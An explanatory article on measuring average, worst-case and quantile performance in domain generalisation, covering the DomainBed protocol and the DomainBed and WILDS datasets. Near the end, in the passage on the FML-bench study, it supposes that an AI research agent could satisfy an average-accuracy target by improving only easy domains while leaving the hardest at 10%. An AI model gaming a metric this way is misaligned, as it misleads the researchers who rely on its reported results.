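# Measuring worst-case and tail performance under domain shift when there are few test domains

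## What do average, worst-case and tail performance mean when data come from different domains?

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources, called domains, so that it can make predictions on data from a domain absent from its training. A domain may be a hospital, a camera, a country or a drawing style. The problem is common because people seldom use a model only where they gathered its training data. Researchers mostly score their methods by average accuracy over a few unseen domains, but the people who rely on a model often worry about how badly it will do at the hospital or camera where it does worst.

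### One case: photographs from different cameras

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or movement. They train a classifier on labelled photographs from existing cameras, then use it on photographs from cameras they add later. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes a test of this task with 203,029 photographs, 323 cameras and 182 species. Lighting, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the mix of animals all vary between cameras. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, found a strong correlation between certain cameras and certain labels, so a classifier may do well on a familiar camera partly by recognising the place.

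Ordinary testing would not expose this. It sets aside a random share of the photographs for testing and trains the model on the rest, so every test photograph comes from a camera that also supplied training photographs. In domain generalisation, the tester sets aside whole cameras. Koh and colleagues tested the model both ways and scored it with macro F1, which averages over species so that a rare animal counts as much as a common one. The model scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from new cameras. The new cameras might stand at harder sites, but Koh and colleagues accept the comparison because they split the cameras at random, which makes the two groups roughly interchangeable.

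*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reported poor generalisation to new camera locations, and *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time infrared photographs from Japan, still lists the drop in performance at unseen locations as a central challenge.

Domain generalisation is easy to confuse with domain adaptation and subpopulation shift. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) distinguishes it from domain adaptation by whether samples from the test domain are available during training; in domain generalisation they are not. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in the training data, but in different proportions. A tester can therefore identify the worst domain from a known list, whereas in domain generalisation the worst domain may be images from a camera that nobody has installed yet.

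### Domain risk and the three goals

Formally, a domain $e$ is a joint probability distribution $P_e$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, here photographs and species. A predictor $f$ is a trained model that assigns a label to each input, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. The domain risk of $f$ is its expected loss on one domain:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

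If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, a camera's domain risk is its error rate, and its accuracy is one minus that risk. The bad tail therefore consists of the cameras with high risk, or equivalently low accuracy.

Averages and quantiles over domains require a probability distribution over those domains. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey et al., 2022) assumes that all domains, both those in the training data and those the model is used on later, come from one distribution $Q$, called the domain distribution. The risk of a fixed predictor $f$ on a randomly drawn domain is then a random number, such as the error rate at a randomly chosen camera. Each predictor has its own risk distribution $T_f$, which is the distribution of this number. The risk distribution is one-dimensional, even though the domain distribution may be very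 complicated because cameras differ in many ways at once.

Three goals follow. The first is to make the mean risk over domains small:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,[R^e(f)]$$

The worst-case goal replaces the mean by the maximum over the set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of all possible domains:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The third goal is to minimise the quantile risk at a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

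$$\min_f \; F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha), \qquad F^{-1}_{T_f}(\alpha) = \inf\{t : \Pr_{e\sim Q}(R^e(f)\le t)\ge\alpha\}$$

The quantile risk at level 0.9 is the smallest risk that the predictor does not exceed on 90% of domains. At $\alpha=0.5$ it is the median, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the worst case, excluding domains to which $Q$ gives probability zero. Eastwood and colleagues propose the quantile as a training target and give an algorithm that minimises it, but it can also be used to evaluate a model trained another way. Koh and colleagues use it this way for Amazon product reviews, treating each reviewer as a domain and reporting the 10th percentile of accuracy over reviewers. Their baseline model had an average accuracy of 71.9% and a 10th percentile of 53.8%.

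A related measure, the superquantile at level $\alpha$, is the mean risk over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of domains. The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) lists conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall among its other names.

Two training methods correspond loosely to the first two goals. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual baseline, minimises the average loss over the pooled training data. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss on whichever training domain currently has the highest loss, so it does not cover domains missing from the training data. When Koh and colleagues tried GroupDRO on online comments, where the test groups also appeared in training, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. It did not beat ERM on any of their other nine datasets, though several of those scores are averages,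 which a worst-case method is not designed to improve.

### A worked example

Suppose there are exactly ten cameras, all equally likely, and two predictors, A and B. The risks below are invented error rates, ordered from each predictor's best camera to its worst.

| Predictor | Ten domain risks, sorted | Mean | 0.9 quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.265 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
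| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.95 | 0.335 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

With ten equally likely domains, the 0.9 quantile is the ninth value in the sorted list. A is better on the mean and the maximum, but B is clearly better on the 0.9 quantile. This is because A does well on eight cameras and badly on two, while B is mediocre on nearly all of them and useless on one.

The level matters as much as the choice of measure. At $\alpha=0.8$ the quantile is the eighth value, which is 0.25 for A and 0.30 for B, so A does better. The quantile also ignores how bad the last camera is. B would have the same 0.9 quantile if its worst risk were 0.36 instead of 0.95. *Robust and Agnostic Learning of Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) criticizes quantiles in general for being "indifferent to anything beyond the threshold". The superquantile does take the last camera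 into account. At level 0.8 it averages the risks of the two worst cameras, which gives 0.625 for A and 0.65 for B.

Real results can look like this too. Eastwood and colleagues compared ERM on 48 unseen camera traps with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every training domain. ERM had the lower mean risk (1.31 against 1.53) and the lower maximum (5.25 against 7.46). IRM had the lower risk at the 0.9 quantile, 2.36 against 2.73. (Risk here is an average loss that can exceed 1.)

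### Why the true worst case needs assumptions

In the example, the ten cameras were all the cameras there are, so finding the maximum only required reading a list. An open-ended set of domains cannot be listed in full. For any predictor and any finite collection of training domains, there could be another domain in which the correct label of every input differs from the predictor's. The training data cannot exclude this domain, because they only carry information about the domains they came from. One can construct such a domain for every predictor, so all predictors have the same worst case, and minimising it gives no reason to choose one over another. Eastwood and colleagues, who cite earlier work by Ben-David, Krueger, Christiansen and their co-authors, therefore call the worst-case problem impossible to solve without restrictions on how domains may differ.

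The imagined domain is absurd for photographs, because a deer is still a deer whichever camera photographs it. Ruling it out is already a strong restriction, since this fixes the relation between picture and species and lets only the pictures vary. Even then, a new camera may produce pictures unlike any in the training set, and handling those requires further assumptions.

A small linear model from the same paper illustrates how a restriction makes the worst case learnable, and what it costs. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn produces a measurement $X_2$:

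$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

The noise terms $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent of $X_1$ and of each other, with mean zero. Assume that these equations hold in every domain and that only the variance $\sigma_2^2$ of $N_2$ changes. The predictor $\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2$ then has the domain risk (its mean squared error)

$$R = (\beta_1+\beta_2-1)^2\sigma_1^2 + (\beta_2-1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + \beta_2^2\sigma_2^2$$

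where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ are the variances of $X_1$ and $N_Y$. Only the last term varies between domains. If $\sigma_2^2$ has no upper limit, any use of $X_2$ leaves the worst case unbounded, so the worst-case solution ignores $X_2$ altogether and sets $\beta_1=1$. Its risk is $\sigma_Y^2$ everywhere. With $\sigma_Y^2=2$, the value in the authors' simulation, that is a risk of 2 in every domain.

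A mixed predictor with $\beta_1=1/3$ and $\beta_2=2/3$ has risk $2/9+4\sigma_2^2/9$. This is about 0.67 when $\sigma_2^2=1$, reaches 2 when $\sigma_2^2=4$, and keeps growing without limit. The cautious predictor therefore has three times the risk in a domain with $\sigma_2^2=1$, but it protects against high risk in domains with very noisy measurements. Whether this is prudent depends on how common those domains are. If they make up fewer than one in ten, the mixed predictor has the lower risk at the 0.9 quantile. However rare they are, the cautious predictor has the lower maximum risk.

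### The dispute over which goal to pursue

Domain generalisation research began with mean performance across domains. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) proves that its method approaches the best achievable average error as the number of training tasks and the number of examples in each grow without limit. Eastwood and colleagues object that a predictor with a good average can still do poorly on a large subset of domains, as A does on a fifth of its cameras. They also object to the maximum, because it lets outcomes that are unlikely in practice dictate the solution, which tends to be over-cautious as a result. As a compromise, they use a quantile, with $\alpha$ setting the degree of caution. They add that the right measure depends on the application, and that in medicine a person might specify the level.

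The weak point of this compromise is $Q$. $\alpha$ approximates the probability that the model performs well on a new domain only if training and test domains are independent draws from one distribution. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this is rarely true, since hospitals, for example, share funders and service providers. They doubt it even for the camera traps, where they suspect that the test cameras are harder than the training ones. However, Koh and colleagues describe the split as random. If it was, bad luck with only 48 cameras seems the likelier explanation, and Eastwood and colleagues also suggest it. For domains such as drawing styles, it is hard even to say what a random draw would mean, or what share of all styles are sketches.

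The other two goals also require assumptions about the domains, so this is a weaker reason to prefer them than it may seem. The mean in the first formula is taken over $Q$ too, and weighting a benchmark's test domains equally is an implicit choice of $Q$. The maximum requires no probabilities, but it requires the set of possible domains, and the linear model above showed how much depends on that set.

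The superquantile partly protects against a wrong $Q$. It equals the highest mean risk over all reweightings of $Q$ that multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, a standard duality result that Eastwood and colleagues reproduce. At level 0.9, it covers the case where bad domains are up to ten times as common as $Q$ implies. It does not protect against a domain that $Q$ leaves out entirely.

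### The population of domains and the domains tested

All three goals refer to a population, either every camera that $Q$ could produce or every possible camera. A tester cannot observe the whole population, so they compute a mean, a quantile or a maximum from $m$ domains with $n$ examples in each. This estimate can differ a good deal from the population quantity of the same name.

Worst-domain accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the domains tested, can only fall or stay the same when the tester adds another domain. For any given predictor, it is therefore never lower than the lowest accuracy over all possible domains. If a tester picks five of the ten cameras at random, half of the possible selections miss the camera where predictor B has a risk of 0.95, and B's highest observed risk is then at most 0.35. Quantiles have a similar problem because, as Eastwood and colleagues point out, the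 unsmoothed distribution of observed risks gives zero probability to any risk above the largest one observed.

Their convergence theorem says that, with high probability, the quantile estimated at level $\alpha$ lies within $\epsilon_1$ of the population quantile at level $\alpha-\epsilon_2$. Here $\epsilon_1$ is the error in the risk values, which shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, and $\epsilon_2$ is the error in the quantile level, which shrinks only as the number of domains grows. Leave-one-domain-out testing, which holds out each domain in turn, does not reduce $\epsilon_2$ because it adds no new domains. For example, a hundred thousand photographs from four cameras give very precise estimates of four domain risks, but still only four draws from the risk distribution.

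## How do benchmarks turn accuracy on held-out domains into one score?

Papers on domain generalisation typically report a single headline score for each method, and many compute it the same way. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sets out the procedure and introduces DomainBed, a software testbed that implements it for image classification. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning methods, so a better score did not necessarily mean a better algorithm. DomainBed fixes these choices for seven datasets.

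The 2020 version of the paper compares nine algorithms, including ERM, using 45,900 trained networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) published a revised version at the ICLR conference with fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks. ERM's overall average accuracy is 67.0% in the first version and 66.6% in the second.

### The protocol step by step

PACS, one of the seven datasets, has four domains: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. The tester scores an algorithm on it as follows.

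1. Split the images of each domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Hold out one domain, say sketches, and train 20 models on the large parts of the other three. Each model gets its own random hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the researcher fixes before training.
3. Pick one of the 20 models by a selection rule and measure its accuracy on the large part of the sketches.
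4. Do the same with art, cartoons and photographs held out in turn, and average the four accuracies.
5. Repeat everything three times with new splits, hyperparameters and initial weights. The dataset score is the mean of the three averages, and its error bar is their standard error.
6. Average the dataset scores over all datasets.

Write $\hat f_{-e,r}$ for the model picked in repetition $r$ with domain $e$ held out, and $A_e$ for accuracy on domain $e$. The score on a dataset with $m$ domains is then

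$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{r=1}^{3}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} A_e(\hat f_{-e,r})$$

With the simplest selection rule, scoring one algorithm on PACS requires training 240 models (4 held-out domains × 20 hyperparameter settings × 3 repeats). The score uses 12 of them, one for each domain in each repeat. ERM's accuracy is 84.7% on art, 80.8% on cartoons, 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches, for an average of 85.5%. Trying 100 hyperparameter settings instead of 20 did not raise the average (85.2%).

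Except on the two handwritten-digit datasets, every model starts from ResNet-50, a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so a held-out domain is new only relative to the later training.

### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

In ordinary machine learning, researchers choose hyperparameters using validation examples from the same distribution as the test data. In domain generalisation, those examples would come from the test domain, which they aren't allowed to use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that any selection rule assumes something about how the test domain relates to the training domains, and that an algorithm without such a rule is incomplete. DomainBed includes three selection rules.

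Training-domain validation pools the small part of each training domain that was kept out of training and picks the model with the highest accuracy on that pool. If sketches are the test domain, this is the model that does best on new art, cartoons and photographs. This makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.

Leave-one-domain-out validation chooses hyperparameters by testing models on held-out training domains. If sketches are the test domain, the tester trains three copies of the model for each hyperparameter setting, leaving out art, cartoons or photographs, and measures each copy's accuracy on the domain left out. The tester then picks the setting with the best average and retrains the model with it on all three domains. This method assumes that training and test domains come from the same distribution of domains, $Q$, and that the goal is high mean accuracy over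 $Q$. It takes a lot of compute, and each copy trains on one fewer domain than the final model does.

The test-domain oracle picks the model with the highest accuracy on a small part of the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this valid benchmarking, but it gives an idea of how much accuracy could improve with better model selection. They limit the advantage of selecting on test data by checking each of the 20 settings only once, at the end of training, which rules out stopping when test accuracy peaks.

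ERM's average accuracy over the seven datasets is 66.6% with training-domain validation, 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation, and 68.7% with oracle selection, which uses test-domain data. The 3.4-point gap between the two legitimate rules is larger than any algorithm's lead over ERM under either one.

Colored MNIST accounts for 2.1 of those 3.4 points. This dataset consists of coloured handwritten digits in three domains, where colour indicates the right label for 90%, 80% and 10% of the digits, respectively. When the first domain is the test domain, leave-one-domain-out validation trains on one of the remaining domains and checks accuracy on the other, where the link between colour and label is reversed. A model that has learned to use colour does worse there than guessing, so the rule may favour settings under which the model learns almost nothing. This would explain why ERM's accuracy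 on the first domain drops from 71.7% to chance level, 50.0%.

### What the average over domains leaves out

Rotated MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and each of its six domains has a different angle of rotation. In the 2021 version of the paper, ERM with training-domain validation has these accuracies:

| Held-out angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
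| ERM accuracy (%) | 95.9 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

The average error is 2.0%, but no angle has an error close to that. It is 1.1% or 1.2% at the four middle angles, 3.6% at 75° and 4.1% at 0°. All fourteen algorithms have their two lowest accuracies at 0° and 75°. The likely reason is the position of these angles at the ends of the range, since upright digits are not harder to read than tilted ones. When 30° is held out, the model only has to interpolate between training angles such as 15° and 45°. When 0° or 75° is held out, all the training angles lie on one side, so the model has to extrapolate.

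Accuracy at the two end angles is a better guide than the average to how well an algorithm would read digits rotated by 90°, because that task requires extrapolation. The average also depends partly on the designers' choice of angles, which made four of the six tests interpolation. Adding more angles between 0° and 75° would probably raise every algorithm's score without improving any of the algorithms.

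The spread is far wider on Colored MNIST, where ERM scores 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%, for an average of 51.5%. ARM, which gives the classifier a learned summary of the domain as an extra input, achieves the largest gain over ERM on any single dataset (again with training-domain validation). It raises the Colored MNIST average to 56.2%, with accuracies of 82.0%, 76.5% and 10.2%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the two domains on which ERM already did well.

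The same thing happens with industrial measurements as with these two artificial datasets. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained models to diagnose motor faults from vibration and sound, with four operating conditions as domains. ERM's accuracies on the held-out conditions were 42.25%, 83.92%, 76.25% and 77.17%, with a mean of 69.90%. A model trained on data from the first condition reached 99.83% there, so the faults are easy to recognise in that condition and the 42.25% reflects the change of domain.

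### Each held-out domain has its own model

Leave-one-domain-out testing trains a different model for each held-out domain, so no single model has all four PACS accuracies. ERM's 97.2% on photographs comes from models trained on art, cartoons and sketches, while its 79.3% on sketches comes from models trained on art, cartoons and photographs. DomainBed also tunes the hyperparameters separately for each test domain, so the models may differ in learning rate and other settings.

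The score therefore rates a training procedure, in this case tuning and training ERM in a particular way on whichever domains are available. Researchers can reasonably compare procedures, but someone who wants to use a PACS classifier would train it on all four domains, and leave-one-domain-out testing never measures that model. It may well be better than the four tested models because it has learned from one more domain, but no domain is left to test it on.

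Using a different model for each PACS test domain also affects any claim about the tail, because the four accuracies are not a sample from a single risk distribution. They are not independent either, since any two of the models share two of their three training domains. The camera-trap test in WILDS avoids this problem by testing one model on all the new cameras.

### What the average over datasets measures

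The last step of the protocol is to average over datasets. Eastwood and colleagues leave out the two datasets of digits and report ERM's scores on the other five: 77.5% on VLCS, 85.5% on PACS, 66.5% on OfficeHome, 46.1% on TerraIncognita and 40.9% on DomainNet. The mean is 63.3%.

The 63.3% average over the five datasets is hard to interpret as an accuracy. VLCS has 5 classes and DomainNet has 345, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time on one and 0.3% on the other. A mean over domains can estimate the mean over $Q$ if the domains are roughly a random sample, but nobody has proposed a population of datasets from which these five could be a sample. The figure is better understood as an index, like a share index, whose level means little and whose changes depend on how the datasets are weighted.

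The index gives each dataset equal weight, so a domain counts for less when its dataset has more domains. Each of the four domains in VLCS counts for one twentieth of the index, and each of the six in DomainNet for one thirtieth. Averaging directly over all 22 domains would give ERM an average accuracy of about 61.3%. A one-point gain in average accuracy on any dataset raises the index by the same amount, although it removes about 7% of ERM's errors on PACS and less than 2% on DomainNet.

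Changing the list of datasets changes both the level and the gaps. CORAL, an algorithm that makes the mean and covariance of a network's internal features similar across training domains, had the highest overall average in DomainBed. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, print the same dataset scores for ERM and CORAL but average only four datasets. This gives three versions of one comparison:

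| Datasets in the average | ERM | CORAL | CORAL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 66.6 | 67.5 | 0.9 |
| Five, without the digit datasets | 63.3 | 64.6 | 1.3 |
| Four, also without DomainNet | 68.9 | 70.3 | 1.4 |

CORAL ties with ERM on both digit datasets, so including them shrinks its average lead. A single dataset can also widen a gap. GroupDRO averages 1.8 points below ERM over seven datasets, and more than half of that gap comes from DomainNet, where GroupDRO scores 33.3% and ERM scores 40.9%.

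### The finding that made the protocol influential

DomainBed became influential because it found that ERM roughly matched methods designed for domain generalisation when every algorithm had the same network, data augmentation and tuning budget. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that none of the thirteen alternatives beat ERM by more than one point on average, and that no improvement was statistically significant.

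"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" claims that, under every selection rule, no algorithm beats empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one point in average accuracy over seven datasets. Its results do not quite support this. CORAL leads ERM by 0.9 points with training-domain validation and by 0.5 with the oracle, but by 1.8 with leave-one-domain-out validation (65.0% against 63.2%). In the paper's 2020 version, which compared nine algorithms, the claim holds for all three rules. Some leads on single datasets are larger, such as CORAL's 2.2 points on OfficeHome.

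ERM also compared well with published results. Across the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, ERM averaged 81.9%, while the best earlier results for each dataset averaged 81.6%. ERM scored lower on PACS, where another method, RSC, had a published accuracy of 87.8%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC under DomainBed's conditions, it reached 85.2%, slightly below ERM. They do not take this as a refutation of the earlier work, since a better implementation might score higher.

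Two things help explain the near-tie. First, many of the specialised algorithms add a penalty to ERM's loss, and tuning can make the penalty so small that the algorithm behaves like ERM. Second, the choice of network matters more than the choice of algorithm. Replacing ResNet-18, a smaller network common in earlier work, with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead.

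It is less clear whether the finding extends beyond image classification. Dong and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, and conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM. That conclusion fits their sentiment-analysis results, where the best method leads by about one point, but it poorly describes their motor-fault results, where the best method averages 78.23%, more than eight points above ERM.

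Algorithms that tie on average performance can still differ in the tail. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that there probably was progress where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found none, but that it was "invisible through the lens of average performance". This is a conjecture for DomainBed's datasets, because Eastwood and colleagues' evidence comes from datasets with many more test domains.

### Why researchers still report the average

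Papers from 2026 largely keep to the protocol. *DSP-Reg* (2026) and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) both hold out one domain at a time, select models by training-domain validation and average over three random seeds. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) applies the same selection rule to the five datasets used by Eastwood and colleagues. Tables usually list the accuracy on each held-out domain and then the average, which authors tend to emphasise. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), for example, claims the best accuracy on every domain but summarises its advantage as average gains of 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. The advantage disappears in a further test with photographs held out and the whole network fine-tuned, where the new method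 scores 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

The average is now also a target for AI agents that carry out machine learning research. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of such agents, includes a task to improve on ERM on Colored MNIST. The prompt gives average accuracy on unseen test domains as the priority, along with maintaining accuracy on the training domains. An agent could meet this goal as ARM did, by improving on the two easier domains and leaving accuracy on the third at 10%.

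There are good reasons to average accuracy across domains. The average is simple, and researchers can compare a new method directly with older ones if the datasets, network and selection rule match. The average is also less noisy than the minimum because it uses results from every domain, so chance errors partly cancel. On PACS, the standard error of ERM's accuracy is 0.2 points for the average and 1.0 for sketches, the worst domain. On TerraIncognita, which has photographs from four camera-trap locations, it is 1.8 for the average and 3.9 for the worst location. Yeom and colleagues report both average and worst-domain accuracy for versions of five datasets in which some classes are very rare, and the worst-domain figure usually has the larger error bar.

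The average is also easier to compare across tests with different numbers of domains. If the model stays fixed and the domains are drawn at random, the average does not tend to fall as testers add domains, whereas the minimum does.

These error bars only measure how much results vary between runs on the same domains. *DSP-Reg* repeats its experiments over three seeds "to ensure statistical significance", but new seeds only change the random choices made in training and tuning. An error of 0.2 points on PACS means that another run on art, cartoons, photographs and sketches would probably give a similar average. It doesn't measure how much the average would change with four other styles.

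Eastwood and colleagues warn that comparing algorithms by average performance alone can mislead. They still report averages on DomainBed, as other papers do, because they consider a meaningful comparison of tails impossible with four or six domains. Their quantile-minimising algorithm, EQRM, averages 64.1%, between ERM at 63.3% and CORAL at 64.6%.

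## What do the standard multi-domain datasets contain?

The seven DomainBed datasets contain about 788,000 images but only 31 domains. DomainNet has three quarters of the images. It has 59 times as many images as PACS but only two more domains. The counts below come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, and the means are calculated from those counts.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | Mean per domain | What changes between domains |
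|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour matches the label for 90%, 80% or 10% of digits | 2 | 70,000 | 23,333 | what colour reveals about the label |
| Rotated MNIST | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 10 | 70,000 | 11,667 | angle of the digit |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | 2,498 | style |
| VLCS | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 | 10,729 | 2,682 | source of the photograph |
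| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 65 | 15,588 | 3,897 | style and setting |
| TerraIncognita | L100, L38, L43, L46 | 10 | 24,788 | 6,197 | camera location |
| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 | 97,763 | style |

Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST both start from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and their designers made the domains by editing the images. In Colored MNIST every digit is red or blue, and the classifier has to sort the digits into two classes. Shape gives the right class 75% of the time in every domain, so a classifier that ignored colour could score about 75% everywhere. Colour is a better guide than shape in the first two domains and a misleading one in the third. (The paper's description of the dataset lists the colour settings as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, which does not fit the 80% of the middle domain.)

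The usual version of Rotated MNIST rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give each angle its own digits, because otherwise the test digits would be training digits rotated by a few degrees. They also forbid researchers to add rotated copies to the training data, because the designers of a synthetic dataset know in advance which features carry over to new domains, and a method could win by building that knowledge in. They consider it fair to use prior knowledge on the other five datasets.

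In PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, the domains differ mostly in how they depict objects. Together the datasets have 14 domains but only about eight distinct styles, because photographs and paintings or other art appear in all three, and sketches and clip art appear in two each. Good results on all three datasets are therefore less varied evidence than the number of domains suggests.

VLCS and TerraIncognita both consist of photographs. The four domains in VLCS are older image datasets collected by different groups, and they probably differ in choice of scenes and framing. The domains in TerraIncognita are four camera-trap locations.

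Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that in Colored MNIST, the right guess for a red digit depends on the domain. In the other six datasets, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label is right for a given image.

### What a domain stands for

A domain in these datasets can be a setting chosen by the experimenter, a drawing style, an earlier dataset or a camera location. A quantile over domains requires a defined population of domains, but the domains in these datasets were not drawn at random from one.

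For some of the datasets, one could imagine a population of domains. The domain distribution $Q$ for Rotated MNIST might be uniform over all angles from 0° to 75°, but the dataset's six angles are evenly spaced and include both endpoints, which a random draw would almost never produce. TerraIncognita has a more plausible population, since there are many camera traps in the world and one could sample them, but the dataset's description names four locations and gives no sampling rule. For VLCS, $Q$ would have to be a distribution over photograph collections, and it's hard to see what share of all collections LabelMe should represent.

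Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether these are the right datasets. They argue that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a small set of them. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tasks. Their objection matters especially for worst-case performance, because the worst domain of PACS is usually sketches, and few people need to classify sketches with a model that wasn't trained on any.

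Koh and colleagues consider datasets such as PACS and Colored MNIST useful for controlled experiments, but warn that robustness to one kind of shift may not carry over to another. They cite earlier work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

### The ten datasets in WILDS

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to build WILDS around shifts that arise in actual use. Most of its datasets have far more domains than those in DomainBed.

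| Dataset | What the model predicts, and the domain | Training domains | Test domains | Mean examples per domain | Official metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | species in a photograph, by camera | 243 | 48 | 891 | macro F1 over species |
| Camelyon17 | tumour in a tissue image, by hospital | 3 | 1 | 85,054 | average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells, by experimental batch | 33 | fewer than 18 | 2,461 | average accuracy |
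| OGB-MolPCBA | lab test results for a molecule, by scaffold | over 40,000 | tens of thousands | 3.6 | average precision over 128 tests |
| GlobalWheat | position of wheat heads, by imaging session | 18 | fewer than 29 | 139 | accuracy averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | toxicity of a comment, by group mentioned | 16 | the same 16 | groups overlap | rate for the worst group |
| FMoW | land use in a satellite image, by year and region | 5 regions, before 2013 | the same 5 regions, from 2016 | 1,771 or 6,548 | accuracy in the worst region |
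| PovertyMap | wealth from a satellite image, by country and urban or rural area | at most 19 countries | 4 or 5 countries | 428 | lower of urban and rural correlation |
| Amazon | star rating of a review, by reviewer | unclear | unclear | unclear | 10th percentile of accuracy over reviewers |
| Py150 | next piece of program code, by repository | over 5,300 | fewer than 3,121 | 18 | accuracy on class and method names |

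The example counts for iWildCam and Camelyon17 refer to the test domains. For the other datasets, they are averages per domain across all domains. "Fewer than" precedes the number of domains left after removing the training domains, because some of those left are used for validation. The PovertyMap figures come from splitting 23 countries into five folds for cross-validation.

Two of the counts are uncertain. Koh and colleagues report 2,586 Amazon reviewers in total, but 5,008 in the training set. They also report 523,846 images in FMoW, while Zhang, He and colleagues report 141,696 in *NICO++*, a later benchmark.

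Camelyon17 has the fewest domains: five hospitals in the Netherlands, with ten slides of lymph-node tissue from each. Three hospitals are for training, one for validation and one for testing. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive, so accuracy there doesn't estimate accuracy at a typical new hospital. The 85,054 test images also carry less information than the same number of independent images would, because they all come from ten slides and neighbouring images overlap. Each image is 96 pixels wide, and a new one starts every 32 pixels.

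OGB-MolPCBA is at the other end of the range, with 120,084 domains for 437,929 molecules. Each domain is a scaffold, a cluster of molecules with similar structure. With so many domains, a quantile level can be located precisely, but each domain's risk is estimated from only three or four molecules on average. If a model is right 70% of the time on a scaffold's molecules, the accuracy observed on four of them has a standard error of about 23 percentage points. The lowest observed accuracies would then include many scaffolds that scored low only by chance.

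iWildCam lies between the two. Its cameras vary from 1 to 8,494 photographs each, with a median of 194, and a camera with one photograph can only have an accuracy of 0% or 100%. Cameras also differ in which animals pass them. By Zhang and colleagues' count, a species appears at 11.5 cameras on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4, so many species appear at only a few. A low score at one camera may therefore reflect its animals as much as its lighting or background.

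Koh and colleagues randomly split the cameras in iWildCam and the code repositories in Py150, whereas no DomainBed dataset has a random split of its domains. Because the split is random, "the worst tenth of cameras" has a clear meaning in iWildCam, at least for the collection that the cameras came from, which the Wildlife Conservation Society assembled in several countries. That collection may not resemble the cameras that ecologists will install next year.

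Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which the change of domain clearly lowered performance. They left out several where it did not, including one on object recognition for self-driving cars in different places. The WILDS collection is therefore not a random sample of real shifts, and it cannot be used to estimate how often a new domain lowers performance.

### Why the official metrics differ

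The metric for each dataset in WILDS depends on how the model will be used. For domain generalisation, Koh and colleagues typically aim for low average error on the test data. When the test groups also occur in training, they typically aim for low error on the worst group. Several datasets combine the two situations or have a difficulty of their own.

In iWildCam, rare and endangered species matter most to ecologists, but 34% of the photographs contain no animal. A model could gain a lot of average accuracy by recognising empty scenes. Macro F1 prevents this by weighting every species equally. For Py150, the metric counts only class and method names because programmers use code completion most often for those.

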